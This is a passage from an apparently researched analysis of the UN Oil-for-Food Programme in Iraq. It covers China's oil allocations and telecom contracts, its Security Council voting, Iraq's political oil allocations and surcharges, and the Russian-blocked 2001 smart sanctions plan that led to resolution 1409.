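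Over the whole Programme, Chinese recipients got about 10 percent of the oil Iraq allocated, compared with 30 percent for Russians and 15 percent for the French, according to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, another chapter of the 2004 Duelfer report. China bought about 260 million barrels for about $4.9 billion, including purchases by the London subsidiary. If Chinese buyers had earned the same margins as Lukoil and its subsidiary, they would have made between $8 million and $39 million in total. The supply was probably worth more to China than the profit, at least where the oil went to Chinese refineries.

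China's share rose as Iraq was choosing its customers more openly on political grounds, but the timing does not suggest that Iraq was rewarding any particular Chinese vote. China overtook France in allocations in mid-1999, when both countries were abstaining or voting with the majority on the same resolutions. Iraq may simply have wanted a third powerful supporter, and China was a growing market for oil.

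### Telephone networks and fibre-optic cable

Iraq's telephone system was in ruins after the 1991 war. Several Chinese companies wanted to rebuild it, including Huawei, then a young network equipment maker trying to enter markets that Western firms dominated. The equipment needed UN approval because an army could also use it.

In 1999 Chinese diplomats twice asked the 661 Committee to let Huawei supply Baghdad, and the United States and Britain put holds on the contracts (Washington Post reporting, cited in Dou 2025, *Huawei Goes to Iraq*). The applications show that the Chinese government knew of the business and supported it through legal channels. The Post also reported that the work may have gone ahead secretly after the holds.

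On 16 February 2001, American and British aircraft struck five targets near Baghdad. The Pentagon said the strikes had hit a fibre-optic network that helped Iraq aim at allied aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones. Signals in a buried cable are much harder to intercept than radio, so the new network would have improved Iraq's air defenses and deprived American intelligence of a source. Charles Duelfer later wrote that the attacks forced the Iraqis to use radio links "or none at all".

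American officials had complained to Beijing before the strike. According to Scoop's *Is China helping Iraq build a missile defence system?*, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said that during a visit in early January they had raised reports of unauthorised cable projects. In March 2001, the Asian Wall Street Journal's *Sanctions Busting* cited American intelligence sources who said Huawei had helped equip Iraq's air defences.

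Huawei denied making any sales that violated the sanctions, and the Chinese government also denied the allegation. A spokeswoman for China's UN mission promised that China would investigate and would prosecute any company found to have broken the sanctions. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, then told reporters that China had ordered companies working on fibre-optic projects in Iraq to "cease and desist". If Powell described the order correctly, it is hard to reconcile with the denials, because it implies that there was work to stop.

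American-led investigators who worked in Iraq after the invasion reported that Huawei and two other Chinese companies had done extensive work around Baghdad in 2000, including laying fibre-optic cable and installing switches and more than 100,000 telephone lines. They found no evidence that the Chinese government was complicit in supplying prohibited goods, and they suspected that Beijing had stopped some contracts itself. But they also reported that in 2002 a Chinese company used Indian firms as intermediaries to supply more transmission equipment.

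The United States could also apply pressure through its technology exports. In January 2001, a month before the air strike, a Chinese company gave up a $35 million mobile phone contract because it expected difficulty getting key components from an American supplier. Iraqi officials responded by suspending the company's other contracts. At a Senate hearing that November, Gary Milhollin, the head of an American arms control research group, complained that Washington had licensed sales of advanced equipment to Huawei, including high-performance computers. Losing access to such equipment could cost a Chinese firm more than it earned in Iraq.

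The telecommunications trade gives a more specific commercial motive than the Al-Ahdab oil field does. Holds were blocking sales that Chinese firms had already agreed, and China could get those sales moving without ending the sanctions. This helps explain why it was open to a bargain in June 2001. *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support of* (Lynch, 2001) reported that the United States released more than $80 million of blocked Chinese contracts that month while seeking China's support for smart sanctions.

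### Did China object to all sanctions?

China publicly objected to the sanctions on grounds of sovereignty. Since the 1950s its foreign policy had held that states should not interfere in each other's internal affairs. China also had practical reasons to favor that rule. In 1951 the UN General Assembly had recommended an embargo on strategic goods to China over the Korean War, and Western governments had imposed their own sanctions after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A Security Council that could punish governments for how they ruled might also one day take up China's rule in Tibet.

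China voted for both of the main Iraq sanctions resolutions, 661 and 687, according to SIPRI's *UN Security Council voting record on Resolutions 661, 687, 1483, and 1546* (2016). This suggests that it did not oppose sanctions on principle, since it would then have objected from the start. Its votes on other sanctions of the decade were mixed.

| Target | Resolution and year | China's vote |
|---|---|---|
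| Iraq, after it invaded Kuwait | 661 (1990) | For |
| Libya, over the bombing of two airliners | 748 (1992) | Abstained |
| Yugoslavia, over the war in Bosnia | 757 (1992) | Abstained |
| Haiti, after a coup | 841 (1993) | For |
| UNITA, an Angolan rebel group | 864 (1993) | For |
| Sudan, over an attempt to kill Egypt's president | 1054 (1996) | Abstained |
| The Taliban in Afghanistan | 1267 (1999) | For |

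China's voting pattern fits the doctrine fairly well. Iraq had annexed another state, so defending sovereignty in 1990 meant acting against Iraq. Haiti's ousted president wanted the sanctions on the officers who had overthrown him. UNITA was fighting a recognised government, and China did not recognise the Taliban as one. When China abstained, the Council was punishing a government that held power and had China's recognition.

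China made similar distinctions over Iraq. In April 1991 it voted for resolution 687, which dealt with Iraq's weapons and its invasion of Kuwait, but two days later it abstained on resolution 688, which condemned Iraq's repression of its own people. Madeleine Albright's 1997 speech linked the sanctions to Saddam Hussein's removal, which made them look much more like the interference that China opposed. But China was already calling for an end to the sanctions in 1994, so the speech can't explain why China began to oppose them.

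Commerce alone does not explain China's votes. China abstained on Yugoslavia, where it had no large oil interests to protect. Its rule against interfering with foreign governments is also convenient for companies that do business with them. In Sudan, where CNPC was acquiring oil rights in the mid-1990s, the rule and the business interest both favored the same vote, so that case is a poor test of which mattered more.

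Later research suggests that the doctrine of non-intervention influenced China's behavior but did not determine it. Ren, in *China's Non-intervention Policy in UNSC Sanctions in the 21st Century*, found that China insisted on non-intervention in its rhetoric but applied it flexibly at the UN. *China and United Nations Security Council Sanctions*, which compares China's rhetoric with its votes from 1971 to 2016, concludes that the rhetoric often influenced how Chinese officials acted. Its detailed cases are North Korea, Syria and Guinea-Bissau, all from after the Iraq sanctions ended.

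### Why China abstained and let others lead

China's most important abstention came in November 1990, on resolution 678, which authorised the use of force to drive Iraq from Kuwait. China could have vetoed the resolution, but by abstaining it let the resolution pass without supporting a war. The Stimson Center, an American research group, describes the abstention as partly an exchange, in which Western governments softened the hostility they had shown China since Tiananmen.

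China vetoed only two resolutions in the 1990s. In January 1997 it blocked sending military observers to Guatemala, which recognised Taiwan, but let the mission go ahead later that month. In February 1999 it blocked an extension of the peacekeeping force in Macedonia, which had just recognised Taiwan. China was therefore willing to cast a veto alone when its claim to Taiwan was involved, but it never did so for Iraq.

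China did not use its veto for Sudan either, where it had far more invested. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Voting Behavior in the UN Security Council* notes that China abstained whenever the Council voted on the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan, although several resolutions called for sanctions and China had widespread interests in the country. Even large commercial stakes did not usually make China use its veto.

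The United States mattered much more to China's economy than Iraq did. It bought about $100 billion of Chinese goods in 2000, and until that year Congress could challenge China's normal trading terms annually. President Jiang Zemin arrived in the United States on a state visit three days after China abstained on resolution 1134 in October 1997. In November 1999, a month before China abstained on resolution 1284, the two governments agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. A veto of either resolution could have put these gains at risk.

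China avoided most of this risk by letting Russia and France lead. Russia negotiated changes to the resolutions and France, a Western ally, challenged the American case, so Washington faced more prominent opponents than China, and China could join them at the vote. The Stimson Center attributes China's caution with the veto partly to a fear of isolation, and China's later vetoes over Burma in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008 both came alongside Russian ones. This account of China's approach is an inference from its votes, since Chinese officials did not describe their Iraq policy this way.

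China lost some influence by staying quiet. Unlike Russia, it did not get the main change it wanted, the automatic suspension of sanctions, into resolution 1284. But the rising oil allocations suggest that Baghdad did not hold China's caution against it.

China also stopped abstaining on Iraq. Katie Lynch, who counted China's votes from 1999 to 2009 for the New Zealand series China Papers, found five abstentions in 1999, including the two Iraq votes that December. She found two in 2000 and none from 2001 to 2003. In those three years the Council reformed the sanctions, sent inspectors back to Iraq and ended the embargo, and China voted for all of these measures.

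### Al-Ahdab after Saddam Hussein

The Al-Ahdab project lapsed after the invasion, but CNPC got it back on different terms. In August 2008 it agreed to a service contract worth about $3 billion, which paid a set fee rather than a share of the oil (Watkins 2008, *CNPC to develop Ahdab oil field in Iraq*). CNPC held 75 percent of the venture and its partner was Zhenhua Oil, a Norinco subsidiary, so both of the original Chinese companies were involved again. The contract ran for 22 years, and the production target rose to 110,000 barrels a day.

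IDSA, an Indian defense research institute, noted that the deal was unusual because Iraq had cancelled its other oil agreements from Saddam Hussein's time. The old contract gave CNPC grounds to negotiate, but the company accepted much less generous terms than it had signed in 1997. Politics may also have helped. Senior Chinese officials visited Iraq around the time of the deal, and in 2010 China agreed to cancel about 80 percent of an Iraqi debt that had reached some $8.5 billion.

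The Al-Ahdab field was small by Iraqi standards. *China's Iraq Oil Strategy Comes Into Sharper Focus* (Zambelis, 2013) reports that a Chinese oil executive admitted CNPC cared less about profits than about getting "a foot in the door". In 2009 CNPC joined BP at Rumaila, Iraq's largest field, and its subsidiary PetroChina led the group that won Halfaya, which CNPC had discussed with Saddam Hussein's government in 1997. Another state company, CNOOC, took on the Missan fields with a Turkish partner in 2010. By the time Al-Ahdab began pumping in June 2011, CNPC's projects in Iraq were its largest investment in the Middle East, the Washington Times (2011) reported.

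CNPC won these larger fields by accepting low fees and considerable danger. The government that awarded them owed China nothing for its votes in the 1990s. China has since become the biggest buyer of Iraqi oil, taking more than a million barrels a day by 2023. PetroChina took over operations at West Qurna 1 after ExxonMobil left, and S&P Global describes CNPC as the largest Chinese investor in Iraq, with stakes in West Qurna 1, Rumaila, Halfaya and Al-Ahdab.

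## How did Iraq use oil sales to seek influence in the Security Council?

The Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq choose who bought its oil. Iraq used this right to reward countries, companies and politicians that opposed the sanctions, and the recipients could resell the oil at a profit. Iraqi leaders hoped these favors would help end the sanctions, but they weakened the policy in 2000 by demanding secret payments from the same buyers.

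Iraq's campaign against the sanctions began before the oil trade. The historian Samuel Helfont, who has studied the internal files of Iraq's ruling Ba'th Party, argues in *Iraq against the World* (2023) that Saddam Hussein responded to his defeat in 1991 with a campaign of political warfare abroad. Soon after the war, Baghdad ordered all its embassies and party offices abroad to organise against the sanctions, according to a review of the book by Musings on Iraq (2023). Iraqi officials wanted foreigners to contrast "the new world order and the disaster of the Iraqi children" (quoted in Helfont, *Ba‘thist Iraq at the End of History*, 2021). The files are good evidence of what Iraq tried to do, but they cannot show how much it changed foreign governments' policies. From December 1996, Iraq could also offer its supporters money.

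### From open sales to political allocations

Iraq sold oil to almost anyone in the first six months of the UN scheme. An Iraqi official told the Independent Inquiry Committee that the oil ministry had feared run-down facilities and an untested scheme would put customers off. The first buyer was an American, Oscar Wyatt, and BP, Shell and Chevron followed. Vice-president Taha Yassin Ramadan recalled that he and the oil minister, Amer Rashid, had persuaded Saddam Hussein to sell to American companies in the hope that the business would soften American policy. When the policy did not change, Iraq gave the American companies' share to Russian companies.

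Rashid gave American investigators a slightly different account, which appears in *Regime Strategic Intent*. He said that Ramadan and Tariq Aziz came to him in early 1997 and proposed selling oil only to "friendly" buyers, meaning countries that would help get the sanctions lifted and individuals with influence over their governments. Saddam Hussein ordered it. The two accounts are compatible if Iraq introduced the policy gradually and still hoped to win over the Americans.

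When the Programme's second phase began in June 1997, the state oil marketing company started listing "regular" allocations for established oil companies separately from "special" ones for people and organisations that Iraq considered friends. The first such list had only five special entries. In some countries, Iraq allocated oil to the opposition as well as the ruling party.

In June 1998, when Iraq began to favor French, Russian and Chinese companies, a committee of senior leaders took over choosing the oil buyers and divided responsibility for countries among its members. Ramadan, who headed the committee, dealt with Russia, China and the Arab and Islamic countries; Aziz dealt with France and Italy; and the finance minister dealt with Belarus and Ukraine. American recipients still ranked fourth in the phase that began that month, so the decision to stop direct allocations to American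 companies did not take effect immediately.

Saddam Hussein approved the final list for each phase. The Duelfer report, as quoted by RFE/RL, describes a less orderly process than the Volcker inquiry does. In Duelfer's account, ambassadors and the intelligence service also put forward names, and officials managed the system "on an ad hoc basis".

A recipient needed no tanker, refinery or knowledge of the oil trade to make money:

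1. The recipient named a company to sign a contract with Iraq, at the official price the UN had approved.
2. That company resold the oil to an established trader or oil company for a few cents a barrel more.
3. The company or a middleman then paid the recipient a commission out of the difference.

Traders accepted the extra cost because Iraq had granted the right to buy its oil to so few people. The *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005), by a US Senate subcommittee, explains that buyers therefore had to go through them. UN officials saw only the company that signed the contract, so they could not tell from the paperwork who was benefiting.

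### The Russian energy ministry's list

Russia's energy ministry sent Baghdad lists of Russian buyers, and the Independent Inquiry Committee obtained one from May 1999. It bears the ministry's seal and the signature of the minister, Viktor Kalyuzhny. Two months earlier, an Iraqi deputy oil minister had turned down a request from the oil company Tatneft, explaining that his ministry and Russia's energy ministry had a special arrangement and that the Russian ministry had given Tatneft no share for that phase.

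Russian officials confirmed that the ministry nominated companies but denied that it divided the oil among them. When the inquiry showed them the 1999 list, they called it an internal procedure unrelated to the sanctions. They also said the ministry had since been reorganised and they could not identify any relevant staff or records. The letter to Tatneft makes their denial hard to accept.

The arrangement let Russian officials favor some companies over others at no cost to the state budget, as long as Baghdad was willing to sell. This gave the officials their own reason to stay on good terms with Iraq, apart from the oil companies' interests. The ministry's control weakened in the later phases, when more Russian companies approached Baghdad directly.

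### Political recipients in Russia

Most of Russia's share went to large oil companies, but Iraqi records also list parties and politicians. Iraq allocated 125.1 million barrels to the Communist Party, and companies collected 106.9 million of them. In February 1999 the party's leader, Gennady Zyuganov, wrote to Aziz to question a 50 percent cut in the oil allocated through a foundation for friendship with Arab peoples. Zyuganov did not answer the inquiry's letters. In the spring of 2000 Russia sent the 661 Committee an appeal from the party's members of parliament to lift the "inhuman embargo".

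Iraq allocated another 73 million barrels in the name of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, the nationalist leader, and companies collected over 62 million of them. An Iraqi official recalled him saying that the more he received, the better help he would provide. Between May and September 1999, Bayoil, a trading company that financed many of these purchases, sent about $1.68 million to a Liberian company linked to one of its employees. That company sent on almost the same amount, marked as being for Igor Lebedev, which is the name of Zhirinovsky's son. Each transfer took no more than four days. Zhirinovsky said publicly that he had not received "a single cent" from Iraq, and he did not reply to the inquiry.

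Some of Iraq's choices are hard to explain as attempts to gain influence. The Party of Peace and Unity, which never held a seat in the Duma, received 55.5 million barrels. Its leader, Sazhi Umalatova, said her requests to Iraq had never produced an allocation, but she then confirmed her signature on a letter asking Iraq to change the company buying the party's oil.

The Iraqi lists are evidence of whom Iraqi officials believed they were rewarding, but it takes bank records to establish who got the money. For example, Iraqi records put about 4.3 million barrels in the name of Alexander Voloshin, who was the Russian president's chief of staff. In May 2005 the Senate subcommittee's investigators said that he had benefited personally, according to Dawn's *Russians got 33pc of allocation*. Voloshin told the Volcker inquiry that he had never asked for oil and that a letter bearing his name was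 a forgery. The inquiry found that the signature was not substantially similar to known examples of his, and it found no connection between him and the company that bought the oil. Someone else may have used his name.

### Former officials in France and at the UN

Aziz chose most of the French recipients himself. One was Charles Pasqua, a former interior minister who had helped arrange Aziz's visit to Paris in 1993. Iraqi records show 11 million barrels in Pasqua's name in 1999 and 2000. His diplomatic adviser, Bernard Guillet, told the Independent Inquiry Committee that Aziz had offered the oil to thank Pasqua for his support. According to Guillet, Pasqua joked that he would be the king of petrol and then said he hoped Guillet had not accepted. Pasqua denied ever hearing of the offer.

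Guillet said he politely refused. But a businessman who arranged the sale of the oil told the inquiry that he had paid Guillet commissions, and bank records show that Guillet collected $234,000 in cash from the businessman's Geneva account. Guillet admitted collecting the money but denied that it was for his own benefit. In 2013, a Paris court acquitted Pasqua and the other defendants in a trial over the Programme, but an appeal court later convicted Total of bribing foreign officials.

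Jean-Bernard Mérimée was France's ambassador to the UN from 1991 to 1995, while the Council was negotiating the Programme. His name first appeared on an Iraqi list in August 2001, when he was advising Kofi Annan on European affairs. He admitted accepting one oil allocation, which he said Aziz had offered as a personal gesture because he had been a fair negotiator. It earned him $165,725, paid into a bank account in Morocco. He denied knowing about further allocations in his name. Since he had left the Council six years earlier, the oil looks more like a reward for past conduct than an attempt to buy a vote.

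Another former French diplomat, Serge Boidevaix, used French policy as a bargaining point. In an October 1999 letter, he reminded Iraqi officials that France had proposed removing the limit on Iraq's oil exports, and he asked for more than the 5 million barrels he already had. The letter contains no evidence that he had influenced the French proposal.

The inquiry also found that Benon Sevan, who ran the UN office in charge of the Programme, had corruptly received Iraqi oil allocations from 1998 to 2001. Sevan denied wrongdoing.

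### What an allocation was worth

The Communist Party's 106.9 million barrels would have earned about $16 million at Lukoil's margin of about 15 cents a barrel, though the party would have had to share this with the companies that handled the oil.

The Senate subcommittee estimated that Zhirinovsky made $8.7 million on 75.8 million barrels, a margin of between 11 and 12 cents a barrel. The bank records point to almost the same margin. Bayoil financed the purchase of about 14.3 million barrels under two of his contracts in 1999, and the transfers marked for Lebedev come to about 12 cents a barrel.

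| Recipient | Barrels | Gain | Cents per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukoil | 65 million | Nearly $10 million (Duelfer report) | 15 |
| Communist Party | 106.9 million | About $16 million | 15 (assumed) |
| Zhirinovsky, all allocations | 75.8 million | $8.7 million (Senate estimate) | 11–12 |
| Zhirinovsky, two 1999 contracts | 14.3 million | $1.68 million (bank records) | 12 |
| Mérimée | 2 million | $165,725 (bank records) | 8 |
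| Guillet, from oil in Pasqua's name | 11 million | $234,000 (bank records) | 2 |

Economists have reached much larger totals by looking at prices instead of commissions. In *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2006) compared the price gap between Iraqi oil and similar oils during the Programme with the gap before it. They concluded that Iraq had underpriced its oil and collected about $1.3 billion in bribes from the buyers, or 2 percent of its oil revenue. In an earlier version, Hsieh and Moretti (2005) estimated the total underpricing at $5 billion and Iraq's share at between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, which would have left the buyers with $3 billion to $4.3 billion.

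Iraq sold roughly 3.4 billion barrels under the Programme, so $5 billion comes to nearly $1.50 a barrel, about ten times Lukoil's margin. One possible reason is that traders and refiners kept most of the discount and paid allocation holders only a small commission. The $5 billion estimate may also be too high, because Iraq repeatedly interrupted its exports and buyers would have wanted a discount from such an unreliable supplier, even an honest one.

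The $1.3 billion estimate of the bribes is harder to accept. Iraq's ledger, which the Volcker inquiry checked against bank records, shows $228.8 million in oil surcharges, less than a fifth of that amount.

Even by the larger estimate, Russia as a whole gained little. If Russian companies' purchases were underpriced as much as everyone else's, the discount was worth about $1.5 billion over six years, or about 0.1 percent of Russia's economy per year, and foreign traders took part of it. The money mattered much more to the few people and parties that received it, some of whom had some influence in Russian politics.

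Profits from Iraqi oil did not reliably change a country's policy. American companies and individuals made at least $30 million from oil allocations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*. That is about three times Lukoil's reported profit, yet the United States remained the firmest defender of the sanctions.

### How the surcharges undermined the policy

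Iraq's surcharges began at 10 cents a barrel in the autumn of 2000. Iraq raised them to 50 cents at the end of the year, but customers refused to pay. It then settled on 30 cents for oil going to North America and 25 cents for other destinations. It cut the rate to 15 cents in early 2002 and dropped the surcharges that autumn, after the 661 Committee's pricing policy had reduced demand.

Rashid blamed "sycophants" around Saddam Hussein for the idea of surcharges. According to his account in *Regime Strategic Intent*, established buyers from France, Italy, Spain and Russia refused to buy, and Aziz told him that Iraq had "lost all our friends". Rashid was speaking as a prisoner and had good reason to blame his colleagues, but the sales figures support his account. In the phase that began in December 2000, four trading companies, Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol, financed over 60 percent of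 the purchases. None of them came from a country that Iraq particularly favored. Companies registered in Liechtenstein, which has no influence in the Security Council, overtook Russian companies as the largest buyers. All four traders denied knowingly paying surcharges.

The surcharge was also large compared with what Iraq's friends were earning. Mérimée made $165,725 from oil that carried a surcharge of about $621,000, nearly four times as much. He said he knew that Iraq was imposing surcharges but played no part in paying this one. Before the autumn of 2000, a friendly politician could earn a commission on oil sold under a UN-approved contract, with no illegal payment to Iraq. After that, someone had to break the sanctions by paying a surcharge for the politician to earn a commission.

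Iraq pursued Zhirinovsky for unpaid surcharges. Iraqi records show surcharges of more than $5.1 million on five contracts in his name, and an Iraqi official said he had stopped receiving oil because he was behind on payments. In March 2002 Zhirinovsky wrote to Aziz offering a building in central Moscow. Russian property records show that Igor Lebedev transferred a building there to the Republic of Iraq, and the Iraqi embassy reportedly used it as a school. Zhirinovsky denied the deal.

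Russian companies were more willing to pay surcharges than French ones. From March 2001 to December 2002 the Iraqi embassy in Moscow took in over $52 million in cash, almost all of it from Russian firms. Diplomats flew the money to Baghdad in red canvas bags that could each hold $1.5 million. The Russian companies that replied to the inquiry denied paying. Lukoil argued that its subsidiary had earned only $112,255 on the contract in question, too little to cover a $1.12 million surcharge. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to Zhirinovsky* supports Lukoil's denial, because it names Bayoil as the company that paid.

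Iraq made much more money from kickbacks on imports than from the oil surcharges. In mid-1999 it began charging suppliers for transport from the port of Umm Qasr, often at far more than the real cost. A year later it added a general charge of about 10 percent, which it usually called a fee for after-sales service. The two charges brought in about $1.55 billion, on contracts held by more than 2,200 companies. They caused less trouble than the surcharges because suppliers could raise their prices and recover the cost from the UN account, while oil buyers had to pay the surcharge out of their margin on each barrel.

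The surcharges were not worth it for Iraq, because they raised relatively little money and drove away French companies that it had spent three years cultivating. The American-led Iraq Survey Group (ISG) estimated Iraq's illicit income from 1990 to 2003 at $10.9 billion, most of it from trade with neighboring countries outside the Programme. The surcharges contributed about 2 percent of that total.

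### Withholding oil as a threat

Iraq also tried to pressure the Council by cutting off its oil exports. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq stopped selling oil in November 1999 to prevent the Council from adopting resolution 1284. The world price rose by little more than a dollar a barrel that month, and the Council adopted the resolution anyway.

Iraq seemed to have more success early the next year. It reduced exports from January to March 2000 to make the 661 Committee release spare parts for its oil industry. The price rose from $23 a barrel in December to $27 in March, the UN released the parts, and the price fell to $22 by April. But other oil-exporting countries had been limiting their own production and agreed at the end of March to raise it. This probably explains much of the rise and fall in price. When Iraq stopped exports again in June 2001, this time to block smart sanctions,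 the price fell.

Stopping exports could weaken Iraq's effort to win support, because it interrupted sales to the companies and politicians that Iraq was trying to reward.

### Did the recipients give anything in return?

Aziz gave the clearest evidence that Iraq expected something in return for its oil. He told American investigators that he had awarded oil to several French individuals, and that both sides understood the recipients would work for an end to the sanctions or oppose American initiatives in the Security Council. A former Iraqi official involved in the allocations told the Independent Inquiry Committee that Iraq did not require a specific favor, and that expressing support for Iraq was often enough. The official also said that most recipients had approached Iraq first. Rashid's account falls between the two. He said that some people's allocations grew in direct proportion to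 their campaigning against the sanctions.

These statements may all be true of different people. They also call for some caution, because the American investigators warned that their prisoners feared prosecution and tried to shift blame. Aziz had less reason than most to exaggerate this point, since he was describing his own part in a corrupt exchange. But he was talking about individuals, and did not say that the French government had agreed to trade its vote for oil.

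Statistics cannot settle whether Iraq bought votes either. Heaton (2005) studied the contracts for underpriced oil and found that countries with seats on the Security Council received more of them, but warned that it might never be possible to prove that Iraq was trading bribes for votes. The pattern would look much the same whether Iraq was paying for votes or rewarding governments that already agreed with it. France, Russia and China had opposed the sanctions before there was any oil to allocate.

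The Council's votes in 1998 are a better test of whether the oil bought influence. In June of that year, Iraq's leaders began openly choosing buyers by nationality. In September and November, France, Russia and China all voted for resolutions condemning Iraq. If the oil was meant to win their votes, it failed within months, and Iraq did not punish them for it. In the next phase, from the end of November 1998 to May 1999, recipients from Russia, France and China still held the three largest shares of its oil. Iraq had little choice, because the only other permanent members were Britain and the United States.

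## Why did Russia block the sanctions reform of 2001 and accept it in 2002?

Iraq's favors had not stopped Russia from voting against Iraq in 1998, but they seemed to work better in June 2001, when Russia threatened to veto smart sanctions, the British and American plan to free most civilian imports. Russia had complained for years about the harm the sanctions did to Iraqi civilians, so concern for them does not easily explain its opposition. In May 2002 Russia co-sponsored a resolution with the same main provision, although Iraq was again threatening Russian trade.

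### The smart sanctions plan

Britain and the United States designed the plan to preserve the sanctions. Colin Powell, the new American secretary of state, told the Senate in March 2001 that the UN policy was falling apart and that his country was getting the blame for hurting Iraqi children. He wanted to "change the nature of the debate", according to *Iraq sanctions reform* (2002) by CASI, a British group that opposed the sanctions. The Iraq Inquiry later disclosed that John Sawers, Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser, had circulated a paper that month that rested on several "implicit deals". France and Russia would accept continued UN control of Iraq's oil income in return for faster approval of contracts.

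Britain put a draft resolution to the Council in May. It would have let Iraq import anything except weapons and items on a Goods Review List, which the 661 Committee would examine one by one. The existing rules banned whatever had not been approved. Wagner's *UN Security Council Not Likely To Agree on Iraqi Sanctions* says the list had three parts. The first covered items that the inspectors linked to banned weapons. The second came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinates export controls, and the United States wrote the third.

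The other half of the plan would have tightened the sanctions. Iraq's neighbors would have helped stop oil smuggling, perhaps with compensation for lost trade. British intelligence expected Iraq's illicit income to exceed $3 billion that year, so Baghdad had much to lose. It had little to gain from easier imports of consumer goods, because smugglers already brought them in.

### The bargaining of June 2001

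On 1 June the Council extended the Oil-for-Food Programme by only one month, to leave time for negotiation, and said it intended to adopt new arrangements along these lines. Russia voted for this. Three days later Iraq stopped all its oil exports under the Programme for about a month, though it kept smuggling oil to its neighbors. Iraq had earned $18 billion from the Programme in 2000, so the halt probably kept around $1.5 billion out of the UN account.

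The halt reminded Russian companies that Iraq could end their business whenever it liked. *Russians Oppose 'Smart Sanctions'* (Traynor, 2001) reported Moscow's claim that $5.5 billion of oil supplies and more than $2 billion of other contracts were at stake, figures that measure sales rather than profits.

France and China negotiated a shorter list, with cuts that helped their telecommunications firms. France, with China's support, also wanted to allow foreign investment in Iraq's oil industry and to leave Jordan's oil imports outside UN control. On 29 June the United States, Britain, France and China announced that they had agreed on the list.

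France and China may have risked less by agreeing than it seemed. Wagner's *Security Council Moves Closer To Adopting Iraqi 'Smart Sanctions'* reports that an American official later said the two had endorsed the list because they knew they could hide behind a Russian veto. This is plausible, because Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, had sent Powell a letter threatening a veto the weekend before. France's support is therefore weaker evidence that it was willing to defy Baghdad than if the plan had been about to pass.

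### Russia's refusal

Ivanov's letter called the plan "a major threat to Russian trade and economic interests in Iraq", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Blocks Iraq Resolution, Offers Own Draft*. On 25 June Lukoil and two other Russian oil companies joined members of parliament in an appeal to President Putin, claiming that the plan would force Russian companies out of the Iraqi market altogether. Nothing in the British draft would have done that, so the companies could have lost the whole market only if Iraq had retaliated against them.

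Sergei Lavrov gave the Council a fuller set of objections the next day. He said the plan would freeze the sanctions in place without any progress on disarmament. He argued that the American part of the goods list was so vague that it could block equipment for Iraq's energy and oil industries, a direct commercial concern for Russia. He also complained that the draft ignored investment and lacked Iraq's consent. According to the United Nations record of the debate, he openly mentioned the damage to Russia's trade. James Cunningham, the acting American ambassador, replied that he did not understand why governments that had long demanded change were attacking a plan to free civilian trade.

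Russia then proposed its own *Draft Resolution on Iraq* (2001). The Council would suspend the civilian sanctions once the inspectors reported that their monitoring system was fully in place, and would define precisely what Iraq still had to do to disarm. If Iraq stopped cooperating, the Council would "consider" whether to restore the sanctions. This reversed the snapback in resolution 1284, because restoring the sanctions would have needed a decision that Russia could veto. The draft also restated Iraq's duty to repay its foreign debt.

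On 2 July, Britain and the United States gave up without forcing a vote, so Russia blocked the reform without casting a veto. The Council extended the existing Programme by five months.

### What British officials told the Iraq Inquiry

Two British officials who had worked on the plan later explained the refusal differently. One of them, Sawers, told the Iraq Inquiry that the "real reason" was Russia's commercial position, and that the Russians were "fairly open with us" about Iraq's threat to cut off their contracts.

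Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, emphasised Russia's political motives in his evidence to the Iraq Inquiry (2009). He thought Russia would not let a new American administration recast the sanctions without "stepping stones" showing Iraq how to get out of them. Russia still resented the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and the Kosovo war, and suspected that Washington would keep the sanctions whatever Iraq did. Greenstock noted the irony that Russia now passionately advocated resolution 1284, on which it had abstained.

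Evidence from 2001 supports Sawers. Ivanov had put the commercial objection in writing, and a British intelligence assessment of 25 July concluded that Russia blocked the plan because it believed its trade prospects would suffer badly (the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September 2000 to September 2001*). Greenstock himself had warned the Council in June not to let "national economic self-interest" hold up help for Iraqis.

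Iraq also rewarded Russia. Iraq's deputy oil minister promised new contracts because of Russia's "positive role in foiling" the plan, according to the Associated Press's *Iraq Promises Oil Contracts in Exchange* (2001). Over the next six months, Russian firms made deals worth more than $1.4 billion under the Programme. Russia overtook Egypt and France as Iraq's largest supplier, according to UN figures obtained by Lynch for *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer* (2002).

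But Greenstock's explanation fits what Russia had been saying since 1999, and the two accounts are more compatible than they look. Russia needed Baghdad's goodwill to keep its current trade, and it needed the sanctions to end so that it could recover the debt Iraq owed it and develop its oilfields there. The smart sanctions plan threatened both goals because it would have angered Iraq and, by easing civilian hardship, made the sanctions easier to defend for years.

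Relief for civilians seems to have mattered less to Russia than either of these aims. Lavrov argued that the plan would devastate Iraq's economy, but the immediate alternative was the existing system, which was stricter on civilian goods. The plan did, however, offer civilians less than its sponsors claimed. CASI expected the humanitarian gains to be small, because Iraq's main problem was a lack of money and investment to rebuild its public services.

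### From the November compromise to resolution 1409

The Council returned to the plan in November 2001 and unanimously passed Resolution 1382 on the 29th, agreeing to adopt the Goods Review List, subject to refinements, for use from 30 May 2002. The United States in turn accepted Russia's demand for "a comprehensive settlement" of the sanctions question, which committed the United States to very little (Twohey (2001), in *UN Extends Iraq Oil-for-Food Deal*).

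In January 2002 Lavrov proposed an alternative text that Greenstock considered a step backwards. Greenstock dates the breakthrough to around February, when Powell "went serious" about the plan and American and Russian officials began negotiating directly and privately, outside the Council. They agreed on the list in Moscow on 28 March.

Resolution 1409 passed unanimously on 14 May. Its sponsors included all five permanent members. The new procedure, set out in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002), worked as follows:

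1. The supplier's government sent the contract to the UN office that ran the Programme, which had ten working days to register it.
2. Experts from UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency had ten more working days to look for military goods, which remained banned, and for items on the list. If they did not act in time, the contract was approved.
3. A contract with no such items went ahead without the 661 Committee.
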